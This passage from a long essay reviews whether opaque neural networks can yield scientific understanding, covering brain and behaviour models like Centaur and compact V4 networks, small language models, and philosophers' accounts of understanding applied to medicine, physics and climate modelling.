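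Researchers can also learn from networks by comparing them, without knowing what each weight means. Kozachkov and colleagues trained recurrent networks to remember items during a delay. Some of the networks had connections whose strength changed briefly with use, as connections in the brain do. Both kinds coped with distractions, but those with changeable connections lost their abilities more gradually when the researchers damaged them, and their activity was more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. The comparison is evidence about what such connections do for memory.

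The complaint that neuroscientists are "replacing one black box with another" therefore applies to some uses of networks more than others. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson describes a case where it seems to apply. A network that has learned to classify sounds can predict activity in the auditory cortex better than any model based on stated features of the sounds. But nobody knows at first which features the network uses, so researchers have two systems to explain instead of one. Thompson still thinks insisting on simple models would be a mistake, because the true explanation of some brain functions may be complicated. She considers understanding the phenomenon the goal, and thinks an intelligible theory helps scientists reach it.

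Chirimuuta and her critics may disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. She compares individual models, while they consider everything neuroscientists can learn by combining models, experiments and analyses. It is quite possible for neuroscientists to understand the brain better every year even if each new model is harder to understand than the last.

### The contravariance principle

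Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, give a different reason for using capable networks. They think scientists can understand a system by knowing why it has to be the way it is, even without following all its workings. According to the contravariance principle, harder tasks have fewer different solutions. So if a network and a brain can both do a very hard task, they are likely to do it in similar ways.

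For example, a system can tell a white card from a black one in many ways, such as by measuring the brightness of any single point. Far fewer methods can recognise a thousand kinds of object in photographs, whatever the lighting, angle and background. If all of those methods have to detect edges first, that would explain why the brain has edge detectors.

The main evidence comes from networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Although these networks were never trained on brain recordings, their inner layers predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys. Early layers matched V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and later layers matched V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, which lie further along the visual pathway. Cao and Yamins report that these predictions were at least as good as those of models fitted directly to the neurons.

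Cao and Yamins compare three models of V1 that show what a scientist gains and loses with a larger network. The shortest is the formula for a Gabor filter, a striped filter that responds to edges of a certain width and angle. A scientist who knows the formula can picture how a neuron will respond to a tilted bar. The second is a small network by Olshausen and Field that learned to transmit images accurately with as little activity as possible. It developed similar filters, which suggests that V1 has them because they are efficient. The third is a deep network for recognising objects. It predicts the responses of V1 neurons more accurately than either of the others, and it suggests another reason for the filters, that later stages need them to identify things. Cao and Yamins concede that it is considerably harder to follow than the formula.

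Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the principle on 3,400 networks. They trained 50 networks at a time on the same task, starting from different random weights, until all had about the same error. They then measured how much the networks differed. In one of the four tasks, a network receives several streams of signals and must remember the last signal in each. Going from 3 streams to 16 raises the number of possible combinations from 8 to 65,536.

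On harder tasks, the networks were more alike in their activity over time and in their behaviour in an unfamiliar situation, such as a trial twice as long as those in training, but less alike in their weights. The same happened when the researchers made one of the tasks harder by lengthening the delay or asking for an additional answer. Larger networks, on the other hand, were more alike in all three.

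Huang and colleagues' results support only part of the principle, though they say the results validate it. A neuroscientist who trains a network on a hard task may learn how activity in the brain changes over time, but probably not which neurons connect to which. The networks were also all of one type and trained by gradient descent. They may resemble one another for that reason, and the brain might still do the task in another way. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) develops the idea for minimal solutions to hard tasks, which excludes networks that are larger than necessary.

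Networks for recognising objects also seem to solve the task differently from the brain. People classify objects mainly by shape, whereas many of these networks rely more on texture. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, cites an experiment by Sexton and Love, who replaced activity in a network with activity recorded from brains. Even activity from early visual areas produced the right classifications only when they matched it to a late layer of the network. If each layer corresponded to one stage of the visual pathway, early areas should have fitted early layers. Colaço and colleagues argue that such results count against particular claims about a network, such as that its layers match brain areas, but leave open the possibility that networks can explain something about vision.

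### Toy models for toy tasks

The essay in The Transmitter that recommends toy networks for testing methods also makes the bolder claim that models with a few neurons may be all neuroscience needs. Much of neuroscience studies animals that pull one of two levers, or people who press a button when a light flashes, rather than an octopus swimming or a cat stalking a bird. Networks with one to four neurons can do many of these simple tasks. The essay questions the value of studying complex models of them, and compares very large models to Borges's fictional map of a kingdom, which was as big as the kingdom itself.

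The contravariance principle suggests an objection to using toy models of simple laboratory tasks. If easy tasks have many solutions, a three-neuron network that chooses the right lever is weak evidence of how a rat does it, because hundreds of other small networks would probably choose equally well. The simplicity that makes toy models possible would therefore also limit what we can learn from them.

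But the objection applies only to networks trained to do the task. Researchers can also train a small network to predict what a particular rat will do, including its mistakes. Such a network has to match hundreds of choices, many of them odd, and far fewer networks can do that than can get the reward.

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted networks with one to four units to the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. The tiny networks often predicted choices better than the classical models that psychologists had designed by hand, and about as well as much larger networks.

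A classical model typically gives each option a value V and updates it after each choice according to the rule

V ← V + α(r − V)

where r is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and α is the learning rate. If V is 0.5 and α is 0.3, a reward raises V to 0.65 and a disappointment lowers it to 0.35. The psychologist has decided in advance that α is the same whatever the animal currently prefers.

A tiny network doesn't need that assumption. If it has only one unit, it stores all its information about past choices as a single number. Researchers can plot how much this number changes after each outcome against its previous value. A fixed learning rate would produce a straight line, and a curve means that the animal learns faster in some states than in others. Ji-An and colleagues found that learning rates varied in this way, and that animals' tendency to repeat a choice depended on how strongly they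 already preferred it. With two units, researchers can show the changes as arrows on a map, but they could not do this for a hundred units.

These networks are the sort of intermediate model that Chirimuuta's examples leave out. They are as accurate as large networks in the tasks that Ji-An and colleagues studied, and small enough that one diagram can show everything they do. Their accuracy also suggests that an animal's choices in these tasks depend on only a few quantities. The animal may still use many neurons to keep track of those quantities, and behaviour in less restricted settings may depend on many more quantities.

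### Centaur

Binz and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In almost all the experiments, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also made good predictions when the researchers changed the story around a task or, in some cases, gave it a new kind of task.

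The essay in The Transmitter uses Centaur as its main example of an oversized model. Centaur has about 10 million times as many connections as the nervous system of a roundworm and 1,000 times as many as that of a fruit fly, and both animals can make decisions and learn from rewards. The comparison is rough, since a biological connection has more adjustable properties than a single weight in a model. It is also slightly unfair, because a fruit fly can't read instructions and a four-unit network models one person in one task. Centaur covers 160 experiments, and it may need some of its size to do so.

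Other critics doubt that Centaur behaves like a person. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it a memory test and found that it could recall as many as 256 digits, when most people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to always give the same answer. A person would have complied, but Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. It may have learned statistical patterns in the transcripts that have little to do with understanding the task. These objections to Centaur as a model of the mind would apply even if somebody could explain what every weight did.

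A model that nobody understands, such as Centaur, can help psychologists improve a simple model that they do understand. In one experiment, people saw experts' ratings of two products and had to say which product was better. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur had predicted correctly and a simple model had not, and used them to revise the simple model. The revised version predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Centaur's accuracy had shown that the simple model's errors were not just noise, so it was worth looking for what the simple model had missed.

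### Compact models of V4

In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, first released as a preprint in 2023, Cowley and colleagues used a large network to find small ones more systematically. They recorded from neurons in area V4 of macaques looking at images, then trained an ensemble of large networks to predict the responses, averaging the networks' predictions. The ensemble was about 50 per cent more accurate than the object-recognition networks that neuroscientists usually relied on.

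Next, they compressed the ensemble by distillation. For each V4 neuron, they trained a small network to reproduce the ensemble's predictions and removed its unnecessary parts. A compact model had about 5,000 times fewer weights than the ensemble and predicted its neuron equally well. Each compact model covers only one neuron, but even 200 of them together would have only about a twenty-fifth of the ensemble's weights.

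The researchers tested the compact models on living monkeys. They used the models to generate images that should excite a neuron as much as possible, and pairs of similar-looking images that should produce very different responses. When they showed the monkeys these images, the neurons' preferences matched the models' predictions. This is a demanding test because images designed to produce extreme predictions often expose a model's flaws.

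The compact models had similar early filters, but each combined the filters' outputs in its own way. The stimuli a neuron responds to most strongly would therefore depend mostly on the combining step. In one model that detected dots, Cowley and colleagues identified a short series of simple operations that carried out the detection.

Chirimuuta had expected any accurate model of such neurons to be too complicated for people to reason about. The compact models don't refute her, since they are still nonlinear and have many more terms than the early formulas for V1, but they suggest that the function is much simpler than the networks that first captured it. The experiments on monkeys tested which images the neurons prefer, not whether V4 computes those preferences by the same steps as the compact models. A match in outputs doesn't show that the large ensemble uses those steps either. The compact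 models are good evidence that a simple mechanism could produce the responses of both the ensemble and the neurons. To find out whether either uses it, researchers would have to look for the same filters and combining steps inside the ensemble and in V4.

### Less text instead of fewer weights

A language model can be small because it has few weights or because it learns from little text. For linguists, the amount of text may matter more. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, estimate that a child in the United States has heard fewer than 100 million words by age 12. Llama 3 learned from as many as 15 trillion tokens, well over 100,000 times as much.

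The difference affects an old argument in linguistics. The sentences that children hear are compatible with many different grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the right one. Many linguists have concluded that children must be born with some knowledge of what grammars can be like. A network without such knowledge would be a counterexample only if it learned grammar from the same amount of language as a child. The 15 trillion tokens used to train a large network may include plenty of evidence that no child gets, perhaps even linguistics textbooks that discuss the very sentences in the test.

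In 2023 Wilcox and colleagues organised the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words of English, or 10 million in a stricter category. More than half of the text was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40 per cent came from sources intended or suitable for children. The organisers received 162 models. They tested grammar with pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of which is acceptable, and a model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability. The table also shows scores on tests of meaning and on a harder set of questions, many about conversation.

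| Model | Limit on training text | Grammar | Meaning | Harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | None | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| ELC-BERT, the winner | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| ELC-BERT, the winner | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Best of the organisers' ordinary models | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The winning model did as well on grammar as the much larger Llama 2 and scored within a few percentage points of people. The scores for meaning are harder to compare, because the organisers trained the smaller models on each task but gave Llama 2 only a few examples. The competing models did about as well on constructions that linguists had considered especially hard to learn as on the others.

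The winner did not learn like a child, however. It went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, processing at least 45 billion words in total. When the organisers trained it for only 20 rounds, its scores fell slightly, to the level of the other leading models. It also learned from written text, where the words are already separated, whereas children have to find the words in a stream of sound. In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) argue that language models can test claims about what is impossible without innate knowledge, even if they work quite differently from people. They regard such models as how-possibly explanations, and think that current ones don't meet the conditions for explaining how people actually acquire language.

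The small models in the competition are not necessarily easy to understand either. ELC-BERT differs from an ordinary transformer in several ways, and Wilcox and colleagues could connect only one of these differences to human language learning. ELC-BERT separates a word's position from its content, which might make it easier to learn roles such as "subject", but they could not tell how much this had contributed.

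Research on reading shows more clearly that a smaller model can be better for science. People usually take longer to read a word that is hard to predict from the preceding text. Psycholinguists measure this difficulty by surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that a language model gives the word. For years, better language models also predicted reading times better. Wilcox and colleagues cite two recent studies in which this trend reversed, with many newer, larger models predicting reading times worse than smaller ones.

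One possible reason is that large models are better than people at guessing rare words. If a small model gives a rare word a probability of 1 in 1,000, the word's surprisal is about 10 bits. If a large model gives it 1 in 30, its surprisal is about 5 bits, and the model predicts that people will read it quite quickly. People read it more slowly than that because they didn't expect it, so the large model predicts reading times less accurately even though it predicts the text better.

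### Where researchers measured a trade-off

A trade-off between prediction and understanding has two sides, and in these cases researchers measured only one of them.

| Case | Did the larger model predict the brain or behaviour better? | Did anyone test which model people understood better? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoders of the motor cortex | Yes, the recurrent network beat the linear decoders | No |
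| Choices in reward tasks | Mostly not, since networks with one to four units did about as well | No |
| Centaur | Yes, in almost all of the 160 experiments | No |
| Compact models of V4 | No, the compact models were equally accurate | No |
| Reading times | No, many larger models did worse | No |

Researchers measured a gain in accuracy for the decoders and Centaur, but the loss of understanding is a judgement based on what the models look like. That judgement is plausible because even the decoder's builders could not describe how it related firing to movement. But nobody has asked neuroscientists to predict how both kinds of decoder will behave without running them. BabyLM doesn't belong in the table because its tests compared models with the rules of English and were never meant to show which models people find easier to understand.

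Researchers measured little or no loss of accuracy when they used the tiny networks and the compact models of V4 instead of larger networks. It is again an assumption that the smaller networks are easier to understand, but it is better supported here, because researchers used them to find varying learning rates in animals and a procedure for detecting dots.

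## Judging machine-learning models used in science

Most scientists who use a neural network to study disease or the climate can't wait for someone to figure out how it works. They have to decide what they can learn about the world from a network they don't understand, and philosophers disagree about how much that is.

### Link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main obstacle for scientists is link uncertainty rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is meant to describe.

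One of her examples is a program that calculates factorials, such as 7! = 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A recursive program computes 7! from 6!, which it computes from 5!, and so on, and it begins multiplying only when it reaches 1. An iterative program keeps a running product (1, 2, 6, 24, 120, 720, 5,040). A programmer who wants to check the calculation halfway through has a reason to prefer the iterative version. But if a climate model uses 7!, a scientist can use the model to explain the climate without knowing which version computed it.

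Sullivan makes the same point about Schelling's model of segregation. Nobody needs to know which counters moved in which order to see how mild preferences could divide a city. Evidence about real people would make the model a better explanation of real cities, but knowing the order of the moves wouldn't. When Schelling introduced the model, nobody had shown that such preferences affect where people live, so it gave only a how-possibly explanation. In the early 1990s Clark tested it and found limited evidence that preferences are an actual cause, which let people learn more from the model even though the model itself hadn't changed.

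She accepts that a model can be too opaque. If people knew only that Schelling's model turns mixed boards into segregated ones, it would explain nothing. But she thinks networks are not that opaque, because their builders know how they trained and tested them and can partly check which features matter. For example, a saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output, and it might show that a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

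Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. The first classifies moles as cancerous or healthy from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so she thinks the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least in white patients, who supplied most of the photographs.

The second is Deep Patient, which learned from the records of over 700,000 patients and predicts 78 illnesses. It had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its builders suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a test in a patient's record is weak evidence that the patient has it. If they are right, the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which are only a proxy for the illness.

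The third network predicts people's sexual orientation from their photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it told them apart 91 per cent of the time, and for women the figure was 83 per cent. Its builders took this as support for the theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But the network also detected grooming and the conventions of dating pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan also cites research that counts against the theory. She concludes that, despite its accuracy, the network explains the least of the three.

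This comparison is good evidence that link uncertainty matters. But it doesn't show that opacity is harmless, because all three cases are equally opaque.

### Why a network is not like a factorial program

Other philosophers object to the comparison with factorials. A scientist who doesn't know how a program calculates factorials still knows what it calculates, and one short rule gives her the right output for any input. Nobody has such a rule for recognising handwritten digits. Even if images have only 28 × 28 pixels, each either black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. A standard collection gives the right answers for 70,000 images. For almost all the others, the only way to find out what the network will output is to run it. Schelling's model also differs from a network, because he chose its rules himself, while a network acquires its rules during training.

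Saliency maps don't help much with this. A map shows how slightly altering the pixels of one image would change the output, and the map for a similar image can look quite different, so a scientist would need a huge number of maps to learn how the network behaves in general. The maps can also mislead about a single image. If a method produces much the same map after the network's weights are scrambled, the map can't reveal much about what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some widely used methods fail tests of this kind.

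It is also unclear why networks do well on new examples. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the labels of training images, so that a picture of a cat might be labelled "lorry", and networks still learned to give the assigned labels. The networks could therefore memorise a whole training set. When trained with the correct labels, they also classified new images well, so they must have done more than memorise. The usual statistical measures of how easily a model can memorise its data did not explain the difference between the two cases. Theorists have since made progress, but mostly for simplified models such as linear ones.

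A scientist who doesn't know why her network generalises can't rule out that it succeeds for the wrong reasons. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues described a model for deciding which patients to admit to hospital. It was mostly accurate but made harmful mistakes about some patients. This could happen, for instance, if a group of very sick patients had survived because doctors gave them extra care. A model trained on their records would learn that such patients are safe to send home.

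Sullivan could reply that this is link uncertainty again, since the model relies on something that isn't connected with the illness in the right way. But researchers will find it hard to look for evidence of a link if they don't know what the model relies on. Clark could study people's preferences about their neighbours because everybody knew that Schelling's model depended on them. If nobody knows whether the mole network relies on uneven pigment or on the rulers that doctors placed next to suspicious moles, evidence that uneven pigment indicates cancer does little to connect the network with cancer. If researchers find out that the network does use pigment, they understand it better and reduce link uncertainty at the same time.

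Part of the dispute is about the word "understanding". Sullivan is clearly right if understanding only requires that a network predict well, show what is possible or suggest ideas for research. She also seems to be right about objectual understanding, a grasp of how the parts of a subject are connected, because a network can reveal correlations that nobody had noticed. But understanding *why* a patient developed schizophrenia requires something close to the actual explanation, and Deep Patient doesn't supply that. It may not even supply a how-possibly explanation, an account of how the illness could arise, because it shows only that one can predict schizophrenia from medical records.

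### What it takes to understand why

Claus Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), collects the conditions that most philosophers would accept for understanding why something happens. Suppose a forecaster learns from a network that Tuesday will be hot. On his account, she understands why only if

1. she has an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the conclusion that Tuesday will be hot, includes something like a law or a cause, and contains nothing irrelevant,
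2. the explanation is true, or at least fits the evidence in the main respects,
3. she accepts it,
4. she can reason with it, for instance to work out what would happen if the wind changed, and
5. she has good reasons for accepting it.

People can use neural networks to predict the weather well without being able to explain it. In 2021 Weyn and colleagues trained 32 networks to predict temperature and three other variables across the globe. Together, the networks were only slightly less accurate than a leading conventional model, although the researchers had used almost no scientific knowledge about the weather to build them. A forecaster who has checked the networks' record has good reason to believe their prediction that Tuesday will be hot, but she may still be unable to explain why it will be.

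Beisbart thinks the main problem is the first condition, that the network has to contain an explanation. Scientists typically don't know whether it does, and if they don't, they can't accept the explanation or reason with it either. Even if the weights contained a perfect account of how warm air moves north, the forecaster couldn't use it until somebody found it.

A scaled-down version of the network could give the forecaster something to reason with. Suppose this surrogate predicts heat from wind direction and soil dryness. Meteorologists can use measurements and physics to check whether these cause hot days. If they do, the forecaster has an explanation of the heat even if the network never used either factor. How faithfully the surrogate matches the network matters if she wants to understand the network, but much less if she only wants to understand the weather.

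Beisbart's conclusion is about ordinary networks that scientists know little about and use to get predictions. He sets aside networks whose architecture is designed for a particular problem, and he accepts that a network can contribute to understanding as part of a longer investigation.

### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

Duede thinks philosophers worry too much about opacity because they overlook investigations in which scientists use an opaque network to find a hypothesis and then justify it in some other way.

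His first example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that the geometric properties of knots were connected with their algebraic properties, but didn't know how. Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict an algebraic property called the signature, σ, from a list of geometric ones. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so there was probably a connection to find. The researchers then measured which inputs affected the network's error most, and three stood out. Mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. Some specially constructed knots violated their first guess. They revised it and proved that for every hyperbolic knot K,

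|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

where c is a constant and vol and inj are two other geometric properties. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so a mathematician can check it without trusting the network at all.

The second example is about predicting where earthquake aftershocks will occur. Existing theory did this poorly, scoring 0.583 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1. DeVries and colleagues trained a network that scored 0.85, which suggested that the theory was missing something. They compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three, including the largest change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists had not considered these quantities relevant before. In effect, the researchers had replaced the network with a much simpler description of its outputs.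 They didn't need to know whether the network calculated the same three quantities, because they could test the improved theory on earthquakes.

Duede's distinction works best where scientists have an independent test. Mathematicians can look for a proof, and geophysicists can check predictions against new earthquakes. A climate scientist who uses a network to project rainfall in 2090 has no such test, and the projection is itself the claim she wants people to believe. Duede agrees that opacity is a problem in cases like hers.

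Florian Boge and Henk de Regt argue in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics* that discovery can also leave scientists with something they lack the concepts to understand. They describe a network by Iten and colleagues whose very narrow middle layer forces it to compress the information it uses for its predictions into a few numbers. When the researchers trained it to predict the swings of a simulated pendulum, this layer came to represent the two constants in the pendulum's equation. After training on the positions of the sun and planets as seen from the earth, it represented angles in a system with the sun at the centre. The researchers could recognise these quantities because physicists had known about them for centuries.

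Particle physicists may not always be so lucky. They often look for a new particle by calculating its mass from the particles it decays into. For two photons with energies E₁ and E₂ and an angle θ between them, the mass m is given by

m² = 2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ)

in units where the speed of light is 1. Two photons of 62.5 GeV each that fly off in opposite directions give a mass of 125 GeV, about that of the Higgs boson. If many collisions give the same mass, there is a bump in the data at that point.

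Chang and colleagues had a network that was good at picking out collisions involving a hypothetical particle, although its inputs did not include the mass. To test whether it used the mass anyway, they weighted the collisions so that every mass was equally common. For example, if one range of masses contained 200 collisions and another contained 50, each collision would count for 1/200 in the first range and 1/50 in the second. This removed the bump in the mass distribution, and the network then performed badly, so it had apparently been calculating the mass from its inputs.

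The physicists could run this test only because they already had the concept of mass. If a network relied on a quantity that nobody had thought of, they wouldn't know what to remove. Boge and de Regt call the result discovery without understanding. They also doubt that networks will reliably find new phenomena without much help from theory, and think that combining networks with theory would reduce the problem. A narrow layer might also help, because a physicist who finds two unfamiliar numbers in the middle of a network can plot them against everything she can measure, which would be hopeless with a million numbers.

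### Five criteria and two climate models

Sullivan and her critics agree that understanding comes in degrees. Jebeile and colleagues break it down into five criteria, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Intelligibility: scientists can anticipate how the model will behave, if necessary after experimenting with it.
- Representational accuracy: the model captures the physical processes that matter.
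- Empirical accuracy: its outputs match observations.
- Physical consistency: its outputs respect background knowledge, such as the conservation of energy.
- Domain of validity: scientists know in which conditions the model works.

A model that works only in a narrow range of conditions can still give scientists some understanding, provided they know how narrow the range is.

Jebeile and colleagues apply the criteria to an ordinary statistical technique and to a neural network. The statistical case is CH2018, a set of climate scenarios for Switzerland. Global climate models are too coarse to show what will happen in an Alpine valley, so modellers use them to drive finer regional models and then correct the results with a method called quantile mapping. Suppose the hottest tenth of days at one weather station between 1981 and 2010 were above 28 degrees in the regional model, but above 25 in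 the station's measurements. The modellers then change a projected 28 degrees to 25, and correct other temperatures in the same way. This assumes that the model's errors won't change as the climate warms.

The other case is CBRAIN, which Gentine and colleagues built in 2018. A global model with cells about 100 kilometres wide can't represent individual storm clouds. Modellers can put a small physical model of clouds into each of the more than 8,000 cells, but this takes a lot of computing. CBRAIN replaces these cloud models with neural networks. Gentine and colleagues trained the networks on one simulated year of a planet covered entirely by ocean and tested them on the next. The results agreed surprisingly well with those of the original model, and CBRAIN was ten times faster.

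According to Jebeile and colleagues, quantile mapping and neural networks both reduce intelligibility. Quantile mapping can produce patterns that are only statistical artefacts. In CH2018, it tended to exaggerate temperature changes high in the Alps and dampen them in the valleys, for no straightforward physical reason. Neural networks can react strongly to tiny changes in their inputs, and CBRAIN's builders did not vary the inputs to study how their networks behave. The networks' low rating for intelligibility may therefore be partly due to the lack of such experiments.

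Neither technique describes physical processes, although the models they are used with do. The loss of representational accuracy is easier to see in CBRAIN, because its builders replaced equations for clouds with networks that only reproduce the equations' results. Quantile mapping keeps the regional model's equations and adds a step at the end.

Jebeile and colleagues say, with some reservations, that empirical accuracy improves in both cases. The improvement is clear for CH2018, because the modellers adjust its outputs to fit measurements. CBRAIN is only about as accurate as the model it imitates. Its advantage is that scientists can run it for longer, which seems to be a gain in speed more than in accuracy.

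Physical consistency is not guaranteed in either case. A temperature correction and a rainfall correction may each look reasonable but be inconsistent with each other. CBRAIN's networks don't automatically conserve energy or moisture. Gentine and colleagues thought this could be acceptable in weather forecasting but not in climate prediction, presumably because small errors can build up over decades.

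It is also hard to determine the conditions under which either technique is valid. Nobody knows exactly how much warming would make the Swiss corrections stop working. CBRAIN's networks were trained on data without continents, and networks are known to be especially unreliable in conditions that differ from their training data.

### How much the continuum claim shows

Jebeile and colleagues conclude that statistical methods and machine learning belong to the same continuum. Both tend to improve empirical accuracy but worsen performance on the other four criteria, so it would be inconsistent to reject neural networks as black boxes while accepting quantile mapping without question. That seems right, but methods on the same continuum can still differ greatly, and the two cases show only the direction of each change, not its size. Jebeile and colleagues also deny that the methods are on a par,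 and suggest that intelligibility may fall further with neural networks.

Quantile mapping is probably much more intelligible than CBRAIN. Anyone who looks at the correction curve for a Swiss weather station can see, without running anything, that 28 degrees will become 25, although it is hard to know whether that correction will still make sense in 2080. CBRAIN's users can't foresee what its networks will do. Quantile mapping is itself quite intelligible in de Regt and Dieks's sense, even if the projections it produces are hard to interpret.

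The criteria can also give more sharply different results than these two cases suggest. Climate models have persistent errors because of how they represent convection, the rising of warm air that produces storm clouds, and Heuer (2026) argues that machine learning offers a breakthrough. The University of Lausanne's page *Physics-Guided Machine Learning for Climate Modeling* describes how some researchers now build physical knowledge into the networks. An engineer could, for instance, let a network distribute heat among nine of the ten layers of air in a cell and give the tenth whatever is left. If the cell gains 100 units of heat and the network assigns 93 to the nine layers, the tenth gets 7. Energy is then conserved exactly, but the scientists still don't know why the network assigned 93.

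### Simple and complex climate models

Instead of five criteria, Knüsel and Baumberger's *Understanding climate phenomena with data-driven models* (2020) uses three dimensions: representational accuracy, representational depth (roughly, how much of what lies behind a phenomenon the model represents) and graspability. Simple climate models are easier to grasp, while the most advanced ones represent the climate more accurately and in more depth.

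The simplest kind fits on one line. The earth's temperature settles where the sunlight it absorbs balances the heat it loses:

S(1 − α)/4 = εσT⁴

Here S is the strength of sunlight (1,361 watts per square metre), α is the share that the earth reflects (about 0.3), ε is the share of the surface's heat radiation that effectively escapes into space (about 0.61), σ is a physical constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. T comes to 288 kelvins, or about 15 degrees Celsius. If greenhouse gases lower ε to 0.60, the temperature rises by about 1.2 degrees. If more ice raises α to 0.31, the temperature falls by about 1 degree. A reader can tell the direction of both changes without doing the calculation. According to EGU's *Simple is good how we understand climate using idealised models* (2022), models of this kind can also show that the Arctic will warm faster than regions near the equator. This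 requires separate temperatures for different latitudes.

But the formula leaves out wind and rain, and it doesn't show how quickly the temperature will change. Even when scientists add time to the simplest version, it doesn't match complex climate models well, so they typically use two layers instead of one. Climate scientists work with a hierarchy of models, from a single equation to a full simulation. *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* (2024) contrasts weather forecasting, where smaller errors can be reason enough for a more complex model, with climate modelling, where scientists also want to understand the changes they project and so must justify each addition.

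Scientists may know enough about a phenomenon to judge whether a machine-learning model's behaviour is plausible without knowing enough to write the model themselves. Knüsel and Baumberger therefore reject as a false dilemma the claim that scientists either know enough to check a model, and so hardly need it, or know too little to trust it. That dilemma seems to leave machine-learning models no place in such a hierarchy. *Epistemological Issues in Data-Driven Modeling in Climate Research* (2020), a doctoral thesis, discusses models that researchers used to study what drives a certain type of cloud. Researchers can vary one input at a time and compare the response with what they know about the atmosphere. They also have to keep the model simple enough to grasp, so they can't judge every network this way.

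### What a smaller copy of CBRAIN would change

Suppose an engineer distils one of CBRAIN's networks into a copy with 20 neurons that gives nearly the same outputs over the ocean. Scientists could study the copy to understand the original network, or they could replace the original with it in the climate model. These two uses would probably affect the five criteria differently.

| Criterion | Studying the copy to understand the original | Installing the copy instead |
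|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | Rises, as far as the copy is faithful | Rises |
| Representational accuracy | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless its neurons match physical processes |
| Empirical accuracy | Unchanged | About the same or slightly lower |
| Physical consistency | Unchanged, but violations may be easier to find | About the same, since a faithful copy repeats the violations |
| Domain of validity | Scientists may learn more about its limits | Scientists may learn more about its limits |

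The last row is the least obvious. Its criterion is whether scientists know a model's limits, and limits are easier to notice in a small network. A small copy trained on an ocean planet is no more reliable over land than the original, but scientists might see that its response to sea temperature stops rising at 30 degrees because the simulated ocean never got any warmer. They could then test whether the original does the same.

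The engineer also has to choose the size of the copy. A Pareto front can help, because it leaves out every model that is worse than another in either size or error and no better in the other. Suppose copies with 20, 100 and 1,000 neurons have errors of 6, 4 and 3.9 per cent, and a badly designed one with 200 neurons has an error of 5 per cent. The front leaves out the copy with 200 neurons because the one with 100 is both smaller and more accurate. The engineer still has to choose among the other three, but can see that going from 100 to 1,000 neurons reduces the error by only a tenth of a percentage point.

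Climate modellers often want component-level understanding, which means knowing which part of a model is responsible when it goes wrong. A small copy may not provide this. For decades, modellers have compared different climate models in organised projects, traced errors to particular components and improved those components. Most methods for explaining neural networks only relate inputs to outputs, so they don't provide component-level understanding. Some climate researchers therefore want networks with components that people can interpret.

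Modellers can already trace some of CBRAIN's errors to its neural networks. If its tropical storms are too weak, a modeller can put the physical cloud models back and see whether the storms recover. If they do, the networks caused the problem, but she can't tell which part of them did. To go further, she would have to find a group of neurons whose removal damages one function and leaves the rest mostly intact, as researchers did with the 28 neurons Llama uses for addition. A distilled copy could suggest where to look, but its functions might be distributed among its neurons quite differently.

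### What to ask before relying on a network

How much of this a scientist has to worry about depends on what she wants from the network. Suppose a hydrologist's network predicts floods from rainfall, soil and river levels, and has correctly predicted most floods in the past 20 years.

If a forecaster wants to warn a town about tomorrow's flood, Jebeile and colleagues would have her ask whether tomorrow's conditions resemble those of the past 20 years and whether the predictions respect basic physics, such as the amount of water available. Sullivan's critics would also have her ask what the network relies on. If it has learned that a certain dam keeps the river low, its predictions may fail when the owners change how they run the dam. She can give the warning without explaining the flood, but she needs some reason to think that the patterns the network learned will still hold.

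If she wants ideas about what causes floods, she can be much less strict. Duede would have her ask whether she can test an idea without the network, for instance by measuring the soil upstream. Boge and de Regt would want to know whether hydrologists have a concept for whatever the network has picked up. If they don't, the network may predict a new kind of flood without her being able to say what kind it is.

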